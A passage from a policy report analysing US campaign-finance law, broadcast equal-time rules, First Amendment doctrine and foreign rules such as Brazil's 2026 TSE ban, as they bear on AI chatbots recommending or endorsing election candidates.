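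The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* confirms that the FEC's action was limited to fraudulent misrepresentation and added no disclaimer requirements. It also reports that most commissioners appeared to think they lacked the legal authority to go further. If they are right, new rules on chatbots would have to come from Congress. A House bill from July 2026, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, would require political advertisements to disclose AI-generated images, audio and video, but it would not cover ordinary text replies.

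State law is harder to summarise because each state has its own definitions of contributions and expenditures. The best-known state laws on AI in elections target faked images and recordings of candidates. It is unclear whether any state regulates chatbot recommendations as such, and a company would have to check each state's general campaign-finance rules before assuming an endorsement is legal there.

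### Can the FEC decide any of this?

The FEC needs four commissioners to issue advisory opinions, make rules or approve enforcement. It has had fewer than four since a resignation on 30 April 2025, and only two since October 2025. If an AI company had asked during the 2026 midterms whether its chatbot could endorse a candidate, the FEC could not have issued an advisory opinion.

In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC and three other agencies to act on the accuracy and neutrality of AI tools. In their letter (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026), they wrote that AI companies had acknowledged the limits of voluntary safeguards. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day*, an October report on the paralysed commission, opened with their request. Even a full commission could have done little in response, because campaign-finance law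 doesn't require anyone's political advice to be neutral or accurate.

The commission may soon regain its quorum. The Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). They would join the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, bringing the commission to exactly four members. Since the law also requires four votes for these decisions, every one would have to be unanimous, which the 2024 canvassing opinion was not.

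A chatbot case would also join a queue of more than 300 FEC enforcement matters, about a third of which are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The law has stayed in force, however, and Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, notes that the FEC can enforce it once it has a quorum again. The Justice Department never lost its power to bring criminal cases. A company that broke the rules in the 2026 midterms could still face a penalty in 2031.

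## Do broadcasters' equal-time rules reach chatbots?

American broadcasting law, unlike campaign-finance law, requires stations to treat rival candidates alike. The equal-time rule, in section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, applies to radio and television stations that put candidates on air. It does not cover chatbots, and even if it did, an endorsement would not trigger it. A former rule on stations' own endorsements is a closer comparison, but a court forced its repeal in 2000.

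### How section 315 works

Under the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office*, a broadcaster that lets a legally qualified candidate "use" its station must give equal opportunities to every other candidate for the same office. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, enforces the rule.

*Saturday Night Live* triggered the equal-time rule in November 2024, when Kamala Harris appeared in a short skit in the last episode before the presidential election. Donald Trump's campaign asked for equal opportunities, and NBC stations ran two one-minute Trump commercials for free the next day (Columbus, 2026, *Brendan Carr Has a Point About the Equal Time Rule*).

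The rule covers only licensed stations and cable system operators, not streaming services, podcasts, social media or cable channels such as Fox News. Columbus puts the share of television viewing that the rule doesn't cover at about 80%.

A legally qualified candidate must have announced a run and be eligible for the office, and may also need to have qualified for the ballot. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had announced his bid for re-election when he appeared on Stephen Colbert's late-night show in early 2026, but his rivals had no claim to equal time because he had not yet qualified for the ballot.

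A "use" is almost any appearance by the candidate, whatever the subject. From the late 1960s through the 1980s, many stations refused to show Ronald Reagan's old films because his opponents could have demanded free time, according to Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*.

The rival has to ask, and can then claim comparable time and placement, which means a slot that normally draws a similar audience, though not necessarily on the same programme. The rival pays nothing if the first candidate paid nothing, and the station may not censor what the rival says. A station that keeps all candidates off the air has no equal-time obligation.

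The equal-time rule is hard to apply in races with many candidates. Arnold Schwarzenegger announced his run for governor of California on *The Tonight Show* in 2003, in a race with 135 candidates. The show offered the others ten seconds each and then played their answers at the same time, according to Janow (2012).

Congress added four exemptions in 1959, after the FCC decided that even news footage of a candidate counted as a use. A candidate's appearance is not a use if it occurs in a genuine newscast, news interview or live coverage of a news event, or if it is incidental to a news documentary. The FCC later extended the interview exemption to entertainment programs, including *The Tonight Show* and Howard Stern's radio show.

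### The 2026 guidance on talk shows

On 21 January 2026 the FCC (2026) warned television stations not to rely on those rulings. It said that each ruling covered only the programme it was about, and that it had seen no evidence that any current daytime or late-night talk show would qualify for the exemption. An exempt interview programme must be regularly scheduled, the broadcaster or an independent producer must control it, and its makers must choose guests for their news value, not to help or harm a candidate.

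In *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, Terry and Ugland (2026) treat the notice as changing a long-established interpretation. Columbus thinks the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, may be acting in bad faith but is probably right about the law. By his count, *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, hosted current or former Democratic candidates 31 times in 2025 and early 2026 and Republican ones four times. The figures are suggestive, but they don't show how many Republicans declined invitations.

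The guidance quickly affected two talk shows. *The View* interviewed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, on 2 February, and the FCC began an investigation. Two weeks later, Colbert put his interview with Talarico online after CBS warned that broadcasting it could give rival candidates a claim to equal time.

ABC asked the FCC to confirm that *The View* was exempt, relying on a 2002 decision in the show's favour. More than 77,000 public comments followed (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). ABC also complained that the FCC was ignoring conservative talk radio (Shepardson, 2026, *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’*). The FCC had apparently not ruled on the petition by the end of November.

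By then the election had passed. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that *The View* had stopped hosting candidates in the months before it. The 25 November ruling in that headline concerned a separate FCC action, an early review of the licences of ABC's eight stations. Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review as probable retaliation for the network's speech and wrote that it was "not a close case" (de Guzman, *‘Not a Close Case:’ Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration’s Targeting of ABC*, 2026). She did not decide whether *The View* is exempt from equal time.

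### Why the rule doesn't cover chatbots

OpenAI doesn't need a broadcast licence to offer ChatGPT, so it has no station for a candidate to use. The FCC's guidance confirms that the equal-time rule doesn't apply to "other forms of distribution". The rule applied to Colbert's interview on CBS but not to the same interview on the internet.

Congress could extend section 315 to chatbots, but to cover their endorsements it would also have to change what triggers the duty, which is an appearance by a candidate (a "use"). If a television host spent an hour urging viewers to vote for Brandt, Brandt's rival Alvarez would have no right to reply under section 315 unless Brandt himself appeared. A chatbot that endorses Brandt is like the host. The closest equivalent to a use would be a talking likeness of Brandt, supplied by his campaign, that answered voters' questions inside the app.

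### The rule that did cover endorsements

A separate FCC rule, the political editorial rule, once required a station that endorsed a candidate to notify the opponents and offer them time to reply. A companion rule gave a similar right to people whom a station had personally attacked. Both belonged to the fairness doctrine, a broader policy that required stations to air contrasting views on public issues.

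The Supreme Court upheld both rules in Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC in 1969. More people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to refuse some of them licences. The Court reasoned that those who got a licence held it partly on behalf of everyone else, and that the government could require them to give others airtime.

Five years later, in Miami Herald v. Tornillo, the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The two rights of reply were much alike, but newspapers don't need a government licence, and the Court held that forcing an editor to publish particular content violates the freedom of the press.

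The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, after concluding that outlets were no longer scarce, but kept the two reply rules. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the FCC to repeal them. According to the National Association of Broadcasters (2026), a trade group that also opposes section 315, the FCC had failed to explain how the public benefited from rules that interfered with journalists' judgment and discouraged some speech. The repeal therefore left Red Lion in place as a precedent.

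The broadcasters expect the Supreme Court to overrule Red Lion if it gets the chance. They point out that the United States had 7,411 stations in 1969 and 21,626 in March 2026, besides everything available online. Even if the precedent survives, it gives little support for a right of reply to chatbots, because the Court refused to extend its reasoning to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997.

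### Could concentration replace scarcity?

A supporter of such a rule might argue that chatbots have a similar shortage, because a few companies run the ones that most people use. A voter who asks a chatbot for advice also gets a single answer. The Japanese study found that several models favoured the same small party over others with similar positions, so switching chatbots might not change the advice.

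Red Lion offers this argument some support, because the Court also worried that a few licence-holders would monopolise the "marketplace of ideas". The broadcasters cite that passage to argue that the decision is obsolete, since stations no longer dominate the media. But if dominance justified the rule, a company that came to dominate political advice might be open to similar regulation. The Center for American Rights, which defends the regulation of broadcasters, reads Red Lion as a case about scarce frequencies, not scarce information. That reading supports section 315 but not similar rules for chatbots.

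Tornillo is a serious obstacle to the concentration argument. Supporters of the Florida law argued that newspaper ownership was concentrated and that many cities had only one paper left, and they lost. Most people can't afford to train a leading AI model, but most people couldn't afford to start a city newspaper in 1974 either.

Chatbots also look less like a bottleneck than cable television did. A chatbot user can open a competitor's product in seconds, and few American adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, whereas a cable company often controlled the only line into a home. In 1997 the Court let the government make cable companies carry local stations because that duty didn't depend on what the stations broadcast. A duty to balance candidates depends entirely on political content.

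Market concentration would therefore probably not justify equal-time rules for chatbots the way spectrum scarcity has for broadcasters, particularly since the Supreme Court held in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that government may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of balance. Competition law would be a safer response to a dominant company because it can limit the company's market power without regulating its answers.

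### An AI presenter on the radio

A chatbot's words can still reach the public through a licensed station. Suppose an AI presenter on a radio station in Dayton, Ohio, tells listeners on the Friday before the election, "Vote for Brandt on Tuesday." The equal-time rule covers radio as well as television, as Carr confirmed in TheWrap's *FCC Chairman Responds to Kimmel After Equal Time Rule Change*. But Brandt's opponent, Alvarez, can't claim any time, because Brandt has not appeared and the presenter is not a candidate.

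Before 2000, the station would probably have had to notify Alvarez and offer her a reply. The station would have had a weak excuse if it had objected that the endorsement was a quirk of the software and not its editorial opinion, because it chose to put the software on air without supervision.

Suppose Brandt phones in and the presenter interviews him for ten minutes. He has used the station, so Alvarez can ask for a comparable ten minutes unless the interview counts as news. The show is regularly scheduled and the station controls it, but the station must also show that it chose Brandt for his news value. The presenter's earlier endorsement would make that harder to show. If the software also books the guests, the FCC would have to decide whose judgment to examine, with no obvious precedent. The station could avoid the problem by putting the interview only on its website.

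### An equal-treatment duty for chatbots

Robert Siebelink's use of Claude to choose among 61 candidates for governor of California is a good test of what equal treatment might mean for a chatbot. The broadcasters cite the same race in arguing against section 315, saying that stations would rather cover no candidates than make room for all 61. A chatbot has room to describe every candidate, but its users have limited patience for reading about them all.

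Suppose Congress required chatbots to treat all the candidates in a race equally. There are at least four ways to read that duty:

| What "equal" means | With 61 candidates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space in every reply | At 40 words each, 2,440 words, or about ten minutes' reading | Few voters would finish it |
| Equal mentions across all replies | If a million replies name three candidates each, about 49,000 mentions per candidate | Many voters would get names that don't fit their views |
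| A right of reply to each endorsement | 60 replies, or ten minutes at ten seconds each | Rivals would have to learn about private conversations |
| The same method for every candidate | Results may differ widely between candidates | Someone must decide whether the method is fair |

The right of reply would apply the old political editorial rule to chatbots. A station's endorsement was public, so telling the opponents about it harmed nobody. To apply the rule to the advice Claude gave Siebelink, Anthropic would have to tell 60 campaigns that Claude had recommended Xavier Becerra to someone, then deliver their replies to Siebelink, who may have voted already. Anthropic could protect his privacy by inviting each campaign to file one standing reply in advance, but those replies wouldn't address the reasons Claude gave him.

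For chatbots, equal time seems most workable if it means using the same method for every candidate. Candidates who fit a certain kind of voter equally well should then get about the same number of recommendations. An auditor could check this with invented voter profiles, like those the Dutch data protection authority used, without reading anyone's conversations.

But exact ties are rare, and when there is no tie, the result depends on how the chatbot weighs the issues. A regulator would have to decide which weights are acceptable. The dispute over *The View* shows how little broadcasters trust the FCC to judge whether they chose their guests fairly.

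The right of reply is also the only one of the four that leaves much room for a stated preference. A chatbot that told every Californian it would vote for Becerra would fail a test of equal space or equal mentions, and most likely one of equal method. Under a right of reply, it could still state that preference as long as the other 60 candidates could answer.

A company facing any of these duties could comply more easily by refusing to discuss the race at all. Stations did much the same when they stopped airing Reagan's films, as did *The View* when it stopped inviting candidates. The company would then treat all 61 candidates equally, but Siebelink would have to work through the ballot without the chatbot's help.

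## Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's endorsement?

A law that banned chatbots from endorsing candidates, or required them to treat candidates equally, would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts would almost certainly give strong protection to an endorsement that a company ordered, but they might give much less to a preference that nobody planned, because scholars disagree about whose speech it is and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are speech at all.

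Two replies about Brandt, the invented Senate candidate in Ohio, help test the competing theories. In the first, the chatbot answers, "If I had a vote, I would give it to Brandt," because of a training quirk that nobody at the company knows about. In the second, it answers, "Vote for Brandt on Tuesday," because the company's executives have picked Brandt and added a standing instruction.

### Whose speech is it?

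AI companies can argue that they speak through their chatbots. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because, like books and films, they communicate ideas. In 2019 the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued that bots deserve the same protection, however far removed the programmer is from the bot's words. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) applies a similar argument to language models. A company chooses the training data, the model's objectives and what the model should refuse, and Barthold considers these choices as expressive as a newspaper editor's.

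*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), by Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the fullest reply. He argues that people speak through software only if they choose a message and then work to make the software convey it. The designer of a video game about a border post in a totalitarian state does both. A company that trains a general-purpose model instead wants a system that can discuss anything, including subjects its engineers have never thought about. Salib compares training to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the girl says she loves her aunt, the mother has not expressed love for the aunt and may not even like her.

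Salib's argument is persuasive for the unplanned preference. The company didn't choose Brandt, and if it trains its chatbot not to take sides, as Anthropic does, the reply contradicts that aim. The ordered endorsement, however, passes Salib's test, because the executives chose a message and changed the product to deliver it. Salib also doubts that anyone could make a general model express one message reliably. That is a fair objection to instilling a whole outlook, such as Buddhism, but a model can much more easily follow a single instruction about a single race. The wording would vary between conversations, as a canvasser's does.

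Another theory treats the reply as the user's speech. The law professor Cass Sunstein reasons that AI is an instrument, so a government that forbids someone to produce a text with it is regulating a person, even though software generated the words. Salib answers with an example in which Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty writes one that wrongly puts cream in the sauce. The poem, including the mistake, is Betty's speech even though Amber asked for it.

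On this view, neither reply about Brandt is the user's speech, because the user asked a question to hear an answer. A user who asks for a speech supporting Brandt and posts it online has a better claim that the speech is their own. Salib accepts that people who publish a chatbot's words under their own name adopt them as their own speech. A ban on publishing such speeches would therefore restrict the user's speech, even if the chatbot's original reply was nobody's speech.

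Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that little in existing law rules out treating sufficiently advanced AI systems as protected speakers themselves. But the First Amendment currently doesn't cover foreign citizens abroad, who make up most of humanity, and a federal appeals court has held that it doesn't cover a talking cat. The law could change to cover AI systems, but Salib points out that courts would then face strange questions, such as whether every copy of a model has its own rights.

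Salib concludes that the output is nobody's protected speech. He first rules out the developer, the user and the AI system, then the corporation. In Citizens United, the Supreme Court based corporations' speech rights on those of the citizens who form them, so Salib infers that a corporation can't claim protection for words that no person behind it could claim. Other critics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) describes a theory from Stanford law graduates that words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. The unplanned preference clearly fails that test. The executives who ordered the endorsement knew its substance but not its exact words, so on a strict reading the endorsement would fail too. That seems too demanding, because a politician who tells an aide to "put out something supporting Brandt" is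 surely speaking through the aide.

Critics of Salib's conclusion worry about what the government could do if the output were not speech. The law professor Eugene Volokh asks whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor, Ron DeSantis. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, repeats the example and answers, "Of course not." Supreme Court precedents also help the critics. In First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978), the Court struck down a ban on corporate spending in referendum campaigns, reasoning that the value of speech to the public does not depend on its source. That reasoning makes it harder to reject a First Amendment claim merely because no human composed the words.

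Salib thinks the First Amendment still gives some protection to people who want to hear a chatbot's output, as it does when Americans want to hear a foreigner. The dispute is therefore largely about how strong that protection is.

#### The voter's right to listen

Barthold thinks listeners' rights are the strongest argument for protecting AI output. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), a man who wanted to read the *Peking Review* challenged a federal law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down. In Smith v. California (1959), the Court struck down an ordinance that held booksellers responsible for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Booksellers would have stocked fewer books to protect themselves, leaving readers with less to choose from. Barthold infers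 that a state can't get around the public's right to information by regulating the AI company instead of the user.

Salib relies on Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Court accepted that the academics had an interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason for it. If the same test applies to chatbots, a state would need only a legitimate reason to restrict their replies. Sunstein objects that the decision rested on the government's special power over immigration, and Barthold thinks the case favors neither side.

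Lamont seems the better comparison. Like a magazine, a chatbot's reply is text that reaches a reader at home without a foreigner having to cross a border. The Chinese publisher had no more First Amendment rights than the Belgian professor, yet the reader won. But Lamont himself had to tell the government that he wanted communist literature, and a rule about what chatbots may generate wouldn't impose a similar burden on voters. The case therefore doesn't guarantee that courts would apply the strictest test to every rule about AI output.

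Because this theory does not depend on who authored the speech, it protects a preference that no one planned about as well as an endorsement that executives ordered, since a voter may want to hear either. But listeners also have an interest in knowing that executives ordered the endorsement of Brandt, so listeners' rights are a better argument against a ban than against a duty to disclose.

### What the courts have decided

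The best-known American ruling on chatbots and free speech left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

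Conway did not rule out that the output was speech. She also allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's "speech", the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports. The two conclusions are in some tension, since a right to receive speech helps the company only if the output is speech.

Conway took her doubts from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice. Barrett asked whether the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Bambauer objects that film studios also try to give audiences what they want, and nobody doubts that a superhero film is speech. Barrett was also discussing algorithms that sort other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies.

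Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the company to press the speech argument again later in the case, but the case never reached that stage. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and similar lawsuits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. Other judges can still cite Conway's ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

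Goldman also noticed that the company relied on users' right to receive content, which let it avoid saying whether it was the publisher. That could matter if someone later sued it for defamation. An AI company would face a similar choice over an election. If it called an endorsement its own political speech, it could hardly also argue, as Google did over Gmail, that it had only commercial reasons. This would matter little if the company had ordered the endorsement, because corporations may legally spend money on independent endorsements. If the chatbot's preference was unplanned, the company would have to adopt an opinion it never held, so it would probably prefer to rely on the voter's right to hear the reply.

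Several cases in 2026 came close to the question without answering it:

| Dispute | What the court did | Relevance to endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images | A judge refused to block the law on 4 September without deciding the First Amendment question; an appeals court later put the law on hold | Slight: the law covers sexual images of real people |
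| A state legislator's challenge to Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes | An appeals court left the ban in place in February because she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction | Slight: the ban covers deceptive media that people spread |
| Technology companies' challenge to a California law on social media feeds | A judge denied their motions in August | Moderate: the judge considered when an algorithm's choices are the company's speech |

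In the xAI case, the judge found that the company had not shown the immediate, irreparable harm needed for an injunction, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). An appeals court later paused the law, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, but the pause doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The decision to leave Minnesota's election deepfake law in place concerned the legislator's delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Another court blocked California's law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, according to Fortune (2026).

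The California ruling on feeds is the most useful one for chatbots. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, Judge Edward Davila considered the algorithm's input, which is users' own posts, and its purpose, which is to show more of them. He concluded that such an algorithm gives the platform no First Amendment claim of its own. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises him for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

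Under that reasoning, the company might have the least protection for a matched recommendation, because it reflects the voter's views and not the company's. An endorsement the company ordered would be protected, because the company chose it. But a chatbot writes its own text, so another judge could easily treat it differently from a feed.

A lawsuit against OpenAI may produce a clearer precedent. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In October 2026, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that she had asked a federal court to reject the company's First Amendment defence. Even a ruling against OpenAI might not affect endorsements, because helping plan a crime is very different from giving an opinion about a candidate.

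### Three laws that a legislature might pass

Courts use different tests for different restrictions. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most restrictions on political speech fail this test. Courts apply exacting scrutiny to election disclosure rules, and it requires a substantial link between the rule and a sufficiently important government interest. The table assumes an ordinary American company and a law that covers its public chatbot.

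| Law | Likely test | Likely result for an ordered endorsement | Likely result for an unplanned preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on endorsing candidates or stating a preference | Strict scrutiny if the reply is protected speech | Unconstitutional; nearly certain | Probably unconstitutional; much less certain |
| Duty to give balanced answers about candidates | Strict scrutiny, most likely | Unconstitutional; fairly certain | Probably unconstitutional; uncertain |
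| Duty to disclose who chose or paid for an endorsement | Exacting scrutiny | Constitutional if the duty is narrow; fairly certain | Little to disclose, since nobody chose or paid |

#### A ban

Citizens United is the main obstacle to a ban on ordered endorsements. The Court applied strict scrutiny and held that the government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation. It also rejected the argument that corporate wealth would distort the debate. So a state could not justify a ban merely by showing that a large AI company reaches more voters than its critics do.

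In Mills v. Alabama (1966), the Supreme Court rejected a different defence, that voters need protection from last-minute claims that nobody has time to answer. Alabama was defending a law that made it a crime to campaign on election day. It had prosecuted a newspaper editor, James Mills, for an editorial urging voters to change their city's form of government. The Court pointed out that people could still make such claims the day before the election, and that the law would then silence the replies. It struck the law down as applied to editorials. A ban on chatbot endorsements would have the same defect if Brandt's supporters could attack his rival elsewhere while the chatbot could not respond.

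Unlike an editorial's arguments, a chatbot's can be private and personalized for each voter. A court might treat protecting voters from hidden manipulation as a compelling interest, but a complete ban would also cover an honest one-line endorsement, so it would not be narrowly tailored. Some speech restrictions do survive strict scrutiny. In Burson v. Freeman (1992), the Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. A ban on chatbots that endorse candidates on official voting kiosks would be much easier to defend than a statewide ban.

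A state could test Salib's theory by forbidding only those chatbot endorsements that no person at the company had approved. Executives could still support Brandt. The company couldn't easily claim the unapproved endorsements as its own speech, so the case would depend on voters' right to hear them. The law might survive, but it would be hard to enforce without searching private conversations, and a company could evade it by approving the endorsements after discovering them.

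#### A duty of balance

Moody concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform speaks when it selects and orders posts for its main feed according to its own standards, and that Texas's wish for a better balance of opinions could not justify interfering with those choices. The point about Texas's purpose matters even if a court applies a weaker test than strict scrutiny, because any test requires a valid purpose.

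A chatbot company could point to its published guidelines as Facebook pointed to its community standards. OpenAI has decided what it means by objectivity, and a state that imposed its own definition would override that decision. The Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for newspapers in Tornillo, and the scarcity of broadcast frequencies that justified Red Lion doesn't apply to chatbots.

The company's position is weaker when its chatbot leans towards Brandt by accident. The company then has no editorial choice to defend, and a duty of balance would push it towards the neutrality it was already seeking. The majority in Moody also did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A state could therefore argue that an unplanned lean is a product defect, not an opinion. But a regulator would still have to judge whether a description of Brandt's tax plan was too favourable, and courts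 are very wary of giving officials that power over political speech.

#### A duty to disclose

Disclosure is the most promising of the three because it adds information without silencing anyone. In Citizens United, eight of the nine justices upheld the rules requiring those who pay for political advertisements to identify themselves. Those rules don't currently cover an endorsement in a company's own app, but Congress could probably extend them. The chatbot might then have to add one factual sentence about the company, such as "This company's management supports Brandt."

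When a chatbot states a preference its company didn't plan, the most a law could usefully require is a general notice that software wrote the reply and that the reply isn't the company's opinion. Courts allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial notices in commercial advertising under a lenient test from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). It is unclear whether that test covers a chatbot's political answers, because selling subscriptions to a chatbot doesn't make everything it writes advertising.

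A notice that takes a position on a disputed question is much riskier. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked part of a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the platforms' purported health effects. The judge found that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). A warning that "this chatbot has a left-wing bias" would face the same problem, because people disagree about how to measure bias and which answers count as left-wing.

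### Government as customer

The federal government has also tried to influence chatbots' politics by deciding which ones it will buy. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

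The unplanned preference for Brandt would probably not violate the neutrality principle, because nobody built it in deliberately. An agency might still reject the model as unreliable. The ordered endorsement would violate the principle if the instruction was hidden. A matched recommendation should be acceptable because the user supplies the values, so the order is more permissive here than a rule against naming candidates.

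The White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models and get enough documentation to check compliance, such as the vendor's usage policy and a description of the model. Vendors must give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

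The government has more freedom to require neutrality when it is choosing a tool for its own work. If the Department of Veterans Affairs uses a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, the department is communicating with the public, and it may insist that the chatbot endorse nobody, just as it may decide what goes into its leaflets. The company that makes the chatbot can still sell a different version to everyone else, which it could not do under a law requiring every chatbot in the country to be neutral.

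The First Amendment limits what the government can demand as a customer. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that organisations receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the organisations said elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an agency could refuse to use a chatbot that endorses Brandt, but it probably couldn't require the developer to remove the endorsement from its public app.

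In practice the two are harder to separate. Training a second version of a model is expensive, so a company might train a single version to satisfy federal buyers and offer it to the public too. A court would be unlikely to treat this as censorship because it would be the company's own commercial decision. But it could still affect voters in much the same way as a public rule.

A dispute over Anthropic's military contract shows how the government can use purchasing decisions to punish a company. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign companies. Anthropic sued, claiming a violation of its First Amendment rights. Reason's *Government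 Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) quotes the court's 26 March decision in its title. The dispute wasn't about elections, but similar reasoning could protect a company if the government blacklisted it because its public chatbot had endorsed a candidate the government opposed.

### Pressure from state officials

When state attorneys general investigate a chatbot that the public uses, they can't rely on the government's freedom to choose what it buys. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested the answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer-protection law.

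A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is hard to challenge under a law against deceiving customers. A state would have a better case if a company advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to support Brandt. The deception would be the company's false claim about its product, and the state could act against that claim without deciding who deserves to win.

Officials may criticise a chatbot's answers and try to persuade the company to change them, but they may not coerce it. Courts have developed this distinction since Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), as Techdirt's *1st amendment* page explains. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not use threats of legal action to make private companies suppress speech for them. A records demand from an official who can sue the company looks more like coercion than a critical speech does, though attorneys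 general also need to investigate genuine fraud.

In June 2026 Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the JAWBONE Act to strengthen the limited remedies people have when officials suppress their speech by pressuring private companies. Such pressure would be especially hard to prove with a chatbot, because companies retrain their models all the time. A voter who no longer gets a particular answer can't tell whether an official's letter or a routine update caused the change.

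## How do Brazil, the European Union, Canada and other countries treat chatbot voting advice?

Brazil bars chatbots from recommending a candidate, even to a voter who asks for a recommendation. The First Amendment would probably rule out a similar ban in the United States. The European Union and Canada have no such ban. They regulate political advertising, but a free answer to a voter's question is usually not advertising under either system.

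### What Brazil forbids

A special branch of the judiciary runs Brazil's elections, and its highest court, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), writes the detailed campaign rules. On 2 March 2026, seven months before the general election, the TSE's seven judges unanimously adopted *Resolução nº 23.755*, which added a paragraph on AI to article 28 of the court's rules on campaigning.

The paragraph bars internet companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties. The companies also may not give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly". These rules apply even when a user asks. The same paragraph bans sexual images of candidates and advertising that depicts political violence against women.

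Stated preferences and endorsements are plainly illegal under this wording. Matched recommendations are also illegal, because a company that uses the user's own criteria to recommend a candidate is still recommending a candidate. If Mia Taylor had been voting in São Paulo, Claude could not lawfully have told her which candidate would best serve her aims.

A chatbot can safely explain how to vote or decline to give voting advice, but comparing candidates, even neutrally, may violate the ban. About a dozen people typically run for president of Brazil, and a chatbot that describes only the three leading ones has arguably prioritised them. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a voting advice application that ranks parties by a fixed formula, because the ban extends to technology "equivalent" to AI and the court did not define that word.

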